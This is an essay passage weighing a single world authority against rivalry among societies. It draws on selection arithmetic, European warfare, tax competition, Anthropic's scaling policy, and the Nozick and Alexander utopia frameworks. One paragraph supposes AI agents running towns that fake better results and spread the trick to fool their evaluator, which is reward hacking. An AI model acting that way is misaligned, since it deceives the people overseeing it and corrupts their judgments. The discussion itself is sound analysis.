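Mises held that trial and error works when the searcher can recognize the right answer. Someone who has lost a wallet can keep searching because they will know it when they find it. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich could test hundreds of drugs against syphilis because he knew he wanted one that killed the microbe without harming the patient. The football traders, Muir and DeepMind were in a similar position. But a singleton comparing ways of life would have to rely on a score that is partly wrong.

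Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 variants whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The evaluator sees only a score:

score = true value + error

The error also follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is unrelated to the true value. The scores therefore have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the winning score will be about 3.5 (1.41 × 2.51). Half the variance in scores comes from error, so on average only half of the winner's score reflects its true value. The winner is therefore worth about 1.8, while a perfect evaluator would have found a variant worth about 2.5.

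The evaluator has still done much better than random choice, which would average 0. The greater danger is overconfidence, since the winner looks twice as good as it is. This may partly explain why Chinese policies did so much worse after their trials. Testing more variants widens the gap. With 10,000 variants instead of 100, the winner would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7.

Repeating the trials helps only if the errors change from one trial to the next. Suppose the evaluator gives tidy provinces higher scores whether or not people live better there. Those provinces will get the same undeserved bonus in every trial. The table shows the average true value of the winner among 100 variants when the evaluator tests each one several times and averages the scores.

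| Trials of each variant | Error is different every time | Half the error variance recurs | Error is the same every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.04 | 1.77 |

A recurring error also builds up if each winner becomes the starting point for the next round. Suppose the error is entirely a taste for tidiness, and each round produces 100 new variants that differ as much as the first ones did. After ten rounds, the society will have gained about 18 units each of true value and tidiness. The extra tidiness from one round may be harmless, but ten rounds could produce a society that forbids anything untidy.

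The same figures support Millidge's advice to vary the evaluators. Four evaluators with unrelated prejudices will find a winner worth 2.24, even if none of them changes its mind, because their prejudices partly cancel out. If half of their error is a shared prejudice, the result falls to 1.97, and if they are four copies of the same AI system, it may be no better than 1.77. A singleton that wants independent evaluators therefore has to let them form their views separately and avoid correcting the ones it thinks are wrong.

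So far the variants have not reacted to the evaluator, but people and AI systems both learn what a judge rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a thousand AI agents each run a town, and one finds a way to make its town's results look better than they are. If the evaluator accepts the results and the other agents can see how the first one got them, they may copy the trick.

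Emulation, which is supposed to spread good ideas, would then spread a way of deceiving the evaluator. This is worse than random error because once every variant uses the same trick, the evaluator makes the same mistake about all of them. Keeping the variants apart would slow the spread of cheating, but it would also keep them from learning anything useful from one another. A singleton would probably use AI systems to run and judge its provinces, and it could not assume that these systems would make independent mistakes, however many it used.

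Defenders of designed diversity can reply that survival is an imperfect score too, since a good society may lose a war because it is small and a bad one may last because it has oil. If survival measures true value with an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the society that scores highest on survival out of 100 will be worth about 1.1 on average, compared with 1.8 for the one the evaluator picks. Some of this error also recurs, because military power helps a state last whether or not its people live well. Rulers can also cheat, as North Korea's have done by using nuclear weapons to stay in power despite their failures. An evaluator can at least ask people how they live and change its criteria when the answers are bad.

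The reply succeeds against anyone who treats survival as the true measure of a society. The critics can still say that survival and an evaluator make different mistakes, so a world with both has more information than a world with one. In the example, combining the two scores, with more weight on the evaluator's, would raise the winner's value modestly, from 1.77 to 1.87. The gain would be larger if the evaluator were less accurate than it believed. Survival also tests governments that run experiments badly, including those whose evaluators all share the same prejudice. A singleton could ask its provinces to judge it in the same way, but it would still decide how to respond.

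## What does real rivalry cost, and what does it reward?

Survival tests a government only when something threatens it, and the people it governs suffer most of the harm. An evaluator can judge a province without an invasion, though it may judge wrongly. Anyone who argues for rivalry therefore has to account for the harm done by wars and other contests, and to show that the societies that win are ones people have reason to want.

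### Europe's military tournament

Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, according to *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with the economic historian Philip Hoffman. In his book of the same title, Hoffman explains this with a tournament model in which rulers repeatedly fight for a prize such as land, trade or glory. A ruler who enters pays a fixed cost, for things like a navy and a tax office, and then chooses how much to spend on fighting. Each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the total military effort.

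Suppose the prize is worth 100, entering costs 10, and both rulers can raise troops equally cheaply. Each will spend 25 on fighting, because spending more would cost more than it added to the expected winnings. Each wins half the time, so each expects to win 50, spend 35 in total and come out 15 ahead. Together they spend 70 competing for a prize worth 100.

Rulers fight only if they are fairly well matched. Let P be the prize, b the cost of entering, and c₁ and c₂ what the stronger and the weaker ruler pay for the same amount of military effort. Both will fight only if

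P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

If the weaker ruler has to pay three times as much as the stronger one, the prize must be worth at least 160 for both to fight. With a prize of 100, the weaker ruler won't fight, so there is no war and neither army learns anything.

Hoffman attributes Europe's lead to repeated wars between well-matched rulers, whose armies learned from the fighting. Each campaign was another chance to find a better gun or drill, and losers copied winners before the next war. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman's rate of successful fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750. China's emperors seldom faced an equal, and their most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were not much use. The learning in Europe did not depend on eliminating the losers, since monarchs of the major powers almost never lost their thrones after a foreign defeat and could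 fight again.

Rivalry between states was destructive and expensive. The political scientist Jack Levy found that wars involving great powers were under way in 95 percent of the years of the sixteenth century and 94 percent of the years of the seventeenth. States commonly spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets on their armed forces. Britain's military spending took about 12 percent of its national income in the 1780s, roughly twice the American share at the end of the Cold War. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed about five to eight million people, mostly through hunger and disease.

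In the model, rulers do not count those deaths. If the fighting also destroyed crops and houses worth 60, the total cost of awarding a prize worth 100 would be 130, yet each ruler would still expect to come out 15 ahead. The tournament corrected errors in gunnery and tax collection, but not the much larger error of fighting for glory at other people's expense. It also harmed the people whom Europeans conquered overseas, who had never entered the contest.

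### When one loss can end everything

People can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it. Suppose a hundred islands adopt a policy that makes each of them richer but has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying the island that follows it. In a typical year the policy destroys one island, and the other ninety-nine can find out why and give it up. Now suppose the same 1 percent risk applies to all the islands together. The policy looks like a success until it destroys them all, and then nobody is left to learn from it. The chance that they last 200 years is about 13 percent.

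Nuclear weapons gave the world a shared fate of this kind. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. If the chance of such a war is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 39 percent over a century and 92 percent over five centuries.

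Nobody knows the annual risk of nuclear war, and we can infer little about it from the peace since 1945. If the risk were 0.5 percent a year, the world would have had a 67 percent chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war. At 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 92 percent, so the world would probably have avoided one in either case.

But rivals can learn from near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The improvements that followed were agreements that limited the rivalry. Within a year the two governments had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Yet the world's stock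 of warheads more than doubled afterward, to about 70,000 in 1986.

This is the strongest reason to want some authority over war. But a singleton would also make everyone share one fate, since its worst mistakes would reach everywhere. It could end the risk of war between states and still make a different error that nobody survives to correct.

### A race that nobody wants to run

Most rivalry is less deadly, but it can still leave every competitor worse off. Suppose two countries, A and B, each tax company profits. If one cuts its tax, businesses move there from the other. The table shows how well each country does.

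| | B keeps its tax | B cuts its tax |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its tax | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A cuts its tax | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 10. Both governments may already understand this, in which case more evidence won't help them. A race to the bottom differs in this way from the errors that rivalry is supposed to expose.

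The countries may do better if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each country keeps its tax until the other cuts, and then cuts for good. A country that cuts first gains 2 now and loses 4 in every later round, so keeping the tax is worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in three. But this works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and it becomes much harder with many countries.

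In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander describes a contest among a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, a dollar a month, so together they pollute away their whole income. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm installs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches off his filter, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others each lose only a dollar, which is hardly worth a fight, but every farmer has the same reason to switch off his filter, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

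### Falling taxes and cleaner cars

Governments cut corporate taxes in response to one another. The average official rate worldwide fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to less than 25 percent in the early 2020s. The economists Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries lowered their rates by an average of one percentage point, a country tended to lower its own by about 0.7 points. They attribute almost all the fall in those countries' rates to stronger competition after governments let money move freely across borders.

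A response of 0.7 is large, but a race all the way to the bottom would need a response of at least 1. At 0.7, if every country had its own reasons to cut by one point, those cuts would encourage further cuts of 0.7 points, then 0.49, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 points.

In the rich countries of the OECD, corporate tax revenue rose from a little over 2 percent of national income in 1980 to about 3 percent just before the pandemic, even though tax rates fell, partly because governments closed loopholes while they cut rates. But governments compete fiercely for profits that exist mostly on paper. The economists Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies moved more than a third of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. Somin, who regards tax competition as healthy, could say that the fall in rates corrected a mistake. The evidence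 shows that governments follow one another in cutting rates, but whether those cuts were right depends on how much tax one thinks companies should pay.

Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect". California has long had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market is too large for carmakers to ignore. Once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere. German companies that sold cars there already knew how to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. In the 1980s Germany pressed for strict European rules, over the objections of countries whose carmakers specialized in small, cheap cars.

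Standards tend to rise when a large market regulates the product itself and companies would rather build one version than several. California, for example, can ban the sale of cars that pollute too much. Standards are more likely to fall when companies can produce anywhere and still sell to the same customers. Similarly, a country that taxes profits cannot easily stop companies from moving them abroad.

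Vogel's leading example is also a case of designed diversity. California may set its own vehicle emission limits only because federal law lets it apply for permission, and other states may then copy its rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions withdrawing permission for several of these rules, including one that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The federal government had let California lead other states toward stricter rules for decades, but it kept the power to block new ones.

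### Anthropic and the pause

In September 2023, the American AI company Anthropic published a policy on catastrophic risks. It committed to adopting stricter safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped the commitment to pause on February 24, 2026.

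Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a public statement. The company had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it partly succeeded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require AI companies to publish similar ones. Anthropic had also put its own next set of safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. But tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments were moving slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

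Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

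Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. This resembles the strategy in the repeated tax game, where each country keeps its tax until the other cuts. But Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the whole industry, and will adopt the stronger ones once it has strong evidence that the others have done so. If every company did the same, they could all wait for one another indefinitely.

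Williams and Freund make a similar point about the starting level in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but they also show that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The original policy had a narrow exception for extreme emergencies. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They were worried at first but became more favorable. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they welcome the regular public risk reports that Anthropic now requires of itself. They still expect other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

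Other critics were harsher. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), backed by a coalition, accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

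Twelve days later Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. In the simple game a company that holds back alone always loses, so this is weak evidence against the game as a description of the AI industry. But one morning's share price is a poor measure of how much a delay hurts a company, and six weeks is short.

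Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition for staff spreads good practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

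Amodei also proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if reaching a critical level of capability took six more generations of models, the waits would total only twelve weeks. The difference between the two proposed waits roughly indicates how much more Amodei thinks all developers could do together than one company can do alone.

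AI companies are not rivals in the critics' sense, because governments could impose the same rule on all of them, whereas no higher authority could impose one on the governments. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small probably requires an agreement between America and China, because it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. On either view, rivalry between states makes it harder to stop the race between companies.

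### What does winning reward?

A contest that does great harm could still be worth it if it made the world better. MacAskill objects that faster growth or higher fertility does not show that a society is morally superior, and this objection applies even when nobody gets hurt. In passages that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes, he adds that under unrestricted competition, the ideologies that build the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competitors would win. Hanson replies there that expert deliberation has not changed values much so far. He suspects many people want to regulate competition because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose.

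The fear is reasonable if beings can win without living well. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, considers futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent life but eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one, digital minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialized programs, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but nobody is conscious. In another, workers who never play, joke or make art displace those who do. Such pleasures may have survived until now because they were useful, for instance in attracting mates, and they could stop being useful.

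A small disadvantage is enough to displace a competitor if it lasts. Suppose 1 percent of a population of digital workers does nothing but work and copy itself, and grows by 2 percent a year. The rest take some time off and grow by 1.8 percent. After about 2,300 years, the tireless workers will be half the population. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change what evolution rewards. Alexander draws a similar conclusion by generalizing from the fish farms. Competitors who give up something they value for an advantage will displace those who refuse, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. He hopes for a benevolent superintelligence strong enough to end such contests.

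In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks how likely competition is to lead to a future that almost no one would have chosen. The main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Diamond has called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. So rivalry can eliminate a way of life that most people would have preferred, and it may leave nobody able to correct the result.

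This is hard to believe today because rich countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi suspects that the freedom to do so is temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, but if growth in wealth eventually hits a limit, population could catch up with it. Technology also now changes too fast for selection to favor any one set of institutions for long, but selection will have time to work if the changes slow down.

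Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, very strong cooperation among independent powers, or weapons and distances that favor defense so heavily that a society can ignore its competitors. The last of these once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans. The probability that competition decides the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither)

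Assadi does not recommend particular numbers. But someone who thinks each of the three conditions has a 40 percent chance of arising if the earlier ones don't should put the probability of the danger at 22 percent or more (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), provided humanity survives. Only someone very confident that at least one condition will arise can dismiss the danger.

Cooperation may be harder to verify than it sounds. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that was supposed to recognize real nuclear warheads for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program looked correct to expert readers but contained a trick that let a country pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. The country could then claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

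Each of these arguments assumes that people who care about things other than winning will pursue them during the contest and compete less effectively as a result. Assadi mentions an alternative: they could compete as hard as anyone now and use what they gain to pursue their other values once they are safe. The digital workers in the example would give up their time off for a few centuries and keep up with their rivals. This works only if a safe period eventually comes and the long contest has not changed what they want. Assadi also leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be, and warns that a world government built to prevent it might become a tyranny, which could stagnate without ever falling behind a rival.

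### When rulers needed people

Rivalry has a better record than these scenarios suggest, and one explanation is that rulers who wanted power needed willing people. Kant made this argument when he claimed that the danger of war restrains despots. In 1685 Louis XIV ended toleration for French Protestants. Within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, whose lands were still short of people after the Thirty Years' War, offered them land, tax relief and freedom of worship. About 20,000 came. In 1918, during a war that had required almost everyone's effort, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to most women over thirty.

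But a ruler can need people without freeing them. Peter the Great fought Sweden for two decades and paid for his army partly by tightening Russian landowners' control over their serfs. He won, and Russia became a great power. Rivalry helped free Russia's serfs only 140 years later, after the Crimean War convinced the government that serfdom weakened the country. French Protestants had skills that other rulers wanted, and many left France illegally, while most Russian serfs could not leave. Rivalry seems to have rewarded inclusion mainly where people were both useful and able to go elsewhere.

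If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, the first of those conditions fails. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed their taxes, labor and soldiers, and that this pressure will fade as machines supply all three. Countries that live on oil suggest what could follow, since their rulers can often pay for an army without asking taxpayers for much. Norway, the usual counterexample, had a firmly established democracy before it found oil, and it has used the money well.

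Norway, however, does not have to outgrow a hostile neighbor that spends nothing on its citizens. Suppose two rival states have economies run by AI, and each economy grows every year by 20 percent of the share of output the state reinvests. One state spends 30 percent of its output on its people, reinvests the rest, and grows by 14 percent a year. The other spends 5 percent and grows by 19 percent. If they start out equal, the second economy will be about 2.4 times as large as the first after twenty years. Rivalry would then put a state at a disadvantage for looking after people its economy no longer needed.

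A singleton would not need its people either, but it would lose nothing by being generous to them. Its generosity would depend entirely on the values of whoever controlled it. So capable AI could reverse one of the best arguments for rivalry without weakening the case against an unaccountable authority.

### Would people reason well without rivals?

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed keeping competition away from moral reflection. He imagined people delegating work, trade and even war to trustworthy AI systems. They could then take as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, and who won the competition would not shape their conclusions. He admitted that getting rid of competition was "scary" because it checks bad thinking. Without it, a group could devote huge resources to projects that nobody really likes.

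Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, replied that good reasoning might be a product of competition. Our standards of argument and evidence came largely from the European Enlightenment. Other societies adopted them because they were conquered, wanted to avoid conquest, or wanted to match European living standards. Dai suggested that people choose beliefs partly to show intelligence or loyalty, so standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do. In the past, groups that happened on good standards grew more influential, but without competition, nothing obvious would stop the drift.

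Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of its future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed about 20 percent. He attributed 10 percent to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought competitive discipline might cut these in half. He attributed the other 10 percent to "hard" failures, most of which competition would not fix. By his estimates, competition would save about 5 percent of the future's potential value, plus a little more from the hard failures. That is a great deal if the future is large, but he was comfortable on balance with separating competition from reflection.

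These are guesses with no data behind them, and they differ because Christiano and Dai disagreed about people. Christiano expected most societies to recover from bad ideas eventually, so that competition would only have to deal with the exceptions, while Dai feared that almost everyone would go wrong. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline is ever permanent. He considered whether communist China had changed course only because it could not solve basic material problems, but doubted it. Dai replied that he could not show permanent decline either, but that reasoning was already getting much worse, and gave examples from both the left and the right in American politics.

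The history of household farming supports Dai's side more than Christiano allowed. China's leaders had condemned the practice for political reasons, but they tolerated it because people were hungry. A rich singleton could feed everyone however badly it reasoned, so solving a society's material problems may remove a source of correction that doesn't depend on foreign rivals. Christiano suggested keeping some safe kinds of competition, for example by letting states compete to be good places to live while preventing them from going to war.

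Millidge argued for many competing AI systems in January 2026, before leaning toward the view that a singleton could simulate selection. Competition might gradually push such systems away from human values, since those that devoted all their resources to their own growth would outpace those that devoted some to people. But in a world of many systems, if the first powerful AI is badly flawed, its developers can learn from it and build a better one, whereas a singleton has to be right from the start. Millidge observes that researchers in 2015 could not have worked out how to align GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, without seeing it or its predecessors. They found methods that worked fairly well after a few years of trial and error.

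A few bad AI systems need not ruin such a world either. Every society contains criminals, and the rest of the population usually keeps them under control. Millidge thinks well-behaved AI systems could control rogue ones in the same way, unless attack is much easier than defense. In that case, a single rogue system might do immense damage.

The balance between correction and competition depends on how fast each one works. Suppose a world's values are scored from 0 to 1, and in each generation of AI systems, people correct a fifth of the remaining errors and then competition removes 5 percent of the score. The score will settle at about 0.79, or at about 0.49 if people correct only a twentieth of the errors. A singleton with a 60 percent chance of getting its values right at the start, and no way to change them afterward, would score 0.6 on average. Many attempts are therefore better than one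 only while people are still learning quickly from their failures, and only if no failure prevents further attempts.

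## Could one authority keep the peace and leave the rivalry?

War is the form of rivalry most likely to prevent further attempts at correcting errors. An obvious compromise is a single authority that forbids violence but lets communities compete for members and wealth. Two writers have described such a world in some detail, and in both versions a community fails when its members leave.

### Nozick's framework

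The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He names more than thirty people, including Buddha, Casey Stengel, Emma Goldman and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He finds that unbelievable, so he proposes a framework in which people can form any community they like but cannot force anyone else into it. A monastery, a commune and a capitalist town could exist side by side. A community could even ban books or make its members share their earnings, because nobody would have to join it.

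Nozick then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how people could find out what it is. They could use what he calls a design device, working out the best society in advance and then building it. He compares this to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. Or they could use a filter device, which starts with many candidates and removes the ones that fail. This requires less knowledge, because people only have to recognize what they don't want. It can also improve with use, since people who live in better communities tend to have better ideas for new ones and become harder to satisfy.

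In Nozick's filter, people try living in a community and then stay, leave or change it. He insists that they really live there, because he doubts a computer simulation could show how an idea would work. When a community empties, its records remain, so others can try its arrangements again if conditions change, whereas biological evolution cannot easily bring back a discarded mutation.

But a filter can only select from the communities that people start. Nozick says people would be free to stagnate. In a footnote he mentions that a government might get more experiments by taxing people who don't innovate, but his own system would not require any experiments. If most people settled in similar towns and their norms drifted the same way, as Hanson fears, Nozick's authority would do nothing about it.

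### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander, who described the polluting fish farms, developed a more elaborate version in the Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In it, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and strict libertarians each set up their own communities, as do people who want to lose weight and never see donuts at work again.

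The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov, to keep the communities from attacking one another. Its army also acts against harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions, and stops communities from broadcasting to neighbors who don't want to listen. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. If a community uses even slight coercion to keep someone, UniGov burns the city down.

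Children may not know that they can leave, so UniGov enforces strict laws on how communities raise them. A UniGov representative also teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. UniGov can impose extra taxes on people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

| | Nozick's framework | Alexander's Archipelago |
|---|---|---|
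| Who judges | Residents, by joining, leaving or reforming a community. | Residents, though UniGov judges how communities treat children and neighbors. |
| Who can veto | A central authority, but only to stop force and protect the right to leave. | UniGov, on those grounds and also over pollution, unwanted media and child-rearing. |
| What losing means | Members leave, and the community changes, shrinks or empties. | The same, except that a community that traps people faces destruction. |

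Alexander calls UniGov a perfect "night watchman", a state that only protects people from force. Yet it also has powers over pollution, media, education and taxes. Each power solves a real problem. The tax on movers, for instance, limits one kind of race to the bottom. But each also requires UniGov to decide what counts as harm, abuse or unfairness, which makes it an evaluator.

### Can departure replace elimination?

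Alexander himself doubts that many people would leave. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, and Canada has a similar economy and policies many of them prefer. But few people move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs and friends. He thinks the people who do change countries are mostly refugees with nothing to lose or rich people whose money is already in tax shelters, and that governments have little reason to compete for either group.

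Suppose a bad law costs each of a town's 100,000 residents $1,000 a year, and everyone expects to live there for another ten years. Leaving would save each person $10,000 before moving costs. If those costs range evenly from nothing to $50,000, a fifth of the residents will leave. The rest will stay because moving would cost them more than the law does, and together they will still lose $80 million a year. If births exceed deaths by 1 percent of the population a year, the town will return to its old size in about 22 years with the law still in place.

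Large families make departure an even weaker test. If each couple has six children, two-thirds of every generation could leave without the community shrinking. Wealth can also weaken the test. If an oil field pays the town's 100,000 residents $100 million a year, each gets $1,000. If a fifth of them leave, the rest get $1,250 each, so every departure makes staying more attractive.

Detroit lost more than 60 percent of its population between 1950 and 2013, when it filed for bankruptcy. Some people left because of how the city was run, but many followed jobs to the suburbs and other states, and many white residents left to avoid living near Black ones. The population loss reflects all these motives, including racial prejudice. The city still exists, and the people who could least afford to leave suffered most from its decline.

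The threat of leaving can still work. Alexander imagines factory owners who let their remaining workers unionize because the others have already left for a communally owned factory down the road. Leaders do not have to lose everyone before they change course. Competition improved American concrete plants even where few were in danger of closing. In the example of the bad law, losing a fifth of the taxpayers might be enough to get it repealed. But the people who leave first may be the ones who would have campaigned hardest against it.

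### Children and closed communities

A right to leave protects only people who know they have somewhere to go. Nozick saw that children were a difficult case, and he left the problem unsolved. He thought somebody had to tell them about the alternatives, but their parents might not want them to know, for example, about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

American courts have faced a real version of this problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the children might want to go to high school, and that the Court had heard from only one of them. Most Amish children eventually join the church. They may join because they like the life or because they have little preparation for any other, and counting how many leave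 doesn't show which.

Alexander's compulsory class would help, but it conflicts with his rule that each community may decide how much to hear from outside. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines this conflict in a world with advanced AI. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one of its sections, calls it the symmetry problem. Filters and closed borders can protect a small culture from a larger one that would absorb it, but they also trap its members and keep them from learning that they might be wrong. Opening the borders frees the members but exposes their culture to absorption. Aggarwal thinks a solution depends on whether defenses can block manipulation while letting ordinary information through, and treats this as an open question.

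Ramsahoye argues that the central authority would have to contain expansionist cultures and, if defenses against them failed, exclude or even eliminate them. The authority could end up using this power to stop any culture that succeeds. Nozick distinguished imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community, from missionary utopians, who want the same result but only by persuasion. When a new way of life spreads quickly through a hundred towns, an official may find it hard to tell which kind of utopian is behind it, especially if the official dislikes it.

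Some people might also find that no existing community suits them, so Ramsahoye wants groups to have a right to found new ones, as Alexander's wizard allows. Both writers think today's world approximates this arrangement poorly because existing states own nearly all the land. Space might provide new territory, but Reason notes MacAskill's worry that the first settlers' laws could determine who gets access to other planets far into the future.

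### Leaving or arguing

People can respond to an organization that is failing them by leaving it or by trying to change it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice." Exit appeals to defenders of private cities. *Privatized cities are experiments in freedom, not feudalism*, from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, answers the charge that Próspera is feudal. It points out that serfs were born into their position and generally could not leave, whereas anyone who dislikes Próspera can move to another Honduran city.

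That is a good answer for adults who chose to go there. In reply to this way of thinking, the anarchist writer Kevin Carson argues that some things, such as a workplace or a local power grid, need a single policy for everyone who uses them. Users without a vote can only submit to the owner's decision or leave. In the town with the bad law, four-fifths of the residents would be in that position.

Size also makes voice more important. Constantin (2014) observes in *Exit Voice and Empire* that people gain from belonging to large networks, so it often makes more sense to push a dominant group slightly in one's own direction than to start over. Rome's roads and the metric system were useful because so many people shared them. A dissatisfied city might hesitate to give up access to the world's largest market, even if nobody tried to stop it from leaving. It would need influence over the larger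 system, which a guaranteed exit does not provide.

### Real people in the experiment

Some critics object to the experiments themselves. In *The Problems with Longtermism*, a Quillette review of MacAskill's book, Matt Johnson attacks the idea of charter cities for Marxists, anarchists and others. He thinks treating cities where people live as "laboratories" for every imaginable social structure goes against what centuries of democracy have taught. He asks who would vote to be a subject of an anarchist experiment, and whether Marxism really needs another try. He argues that people can learn instead by comparing existing societies and studying past ones, and that culture grows from the bottom up and should not be managed from above.

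One reply is that all governments experiment on people. A government that passes a new national law is trying it on citizens who did not all agree to it, usually without a comparison group that could reveal a mistake. China's one-child policy was a harsher and far larger experiment than the trial in Yicheng. A charter city that people join voluntarily has more consent behind it than most national laws.

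The reply doesn't justify every experiment. A national law may be a gamble, but citizens of a democracy can vote out the people who made it. Residents of a privately run city may have no such power. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new authoritarian metropolises* describes how venture capitalists have turned Romer's plan for poor countries into a plan for private cities free of supervision. Neighbors may not have consented either. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* recounts that Romer met the president of Madagascar in 2008 to discuss a charter city, while anger was growing over a separate plan to lease an area the size of Connecticut to a South Korean company for 99 years. Guards shot and killed 28 protesters, and the president soon resigned.

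Johnson's alternative, learning from existing societies, works only while those societies differ. He dismisses Shenzhen as an experiment because market reforms had already succeeded in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But China could learn from those countries because their governments were free to adopt policies that China had rejected. A singleton with the same institutions everywhere could learn only from the historical record, which is little help with conditions that have never existed. The objection is therefore strongest against experiments on people who have not agreed to them or cannot leave, and weaker against letting willing people live differently.

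### MacAskill's cap and the lock-in paradox

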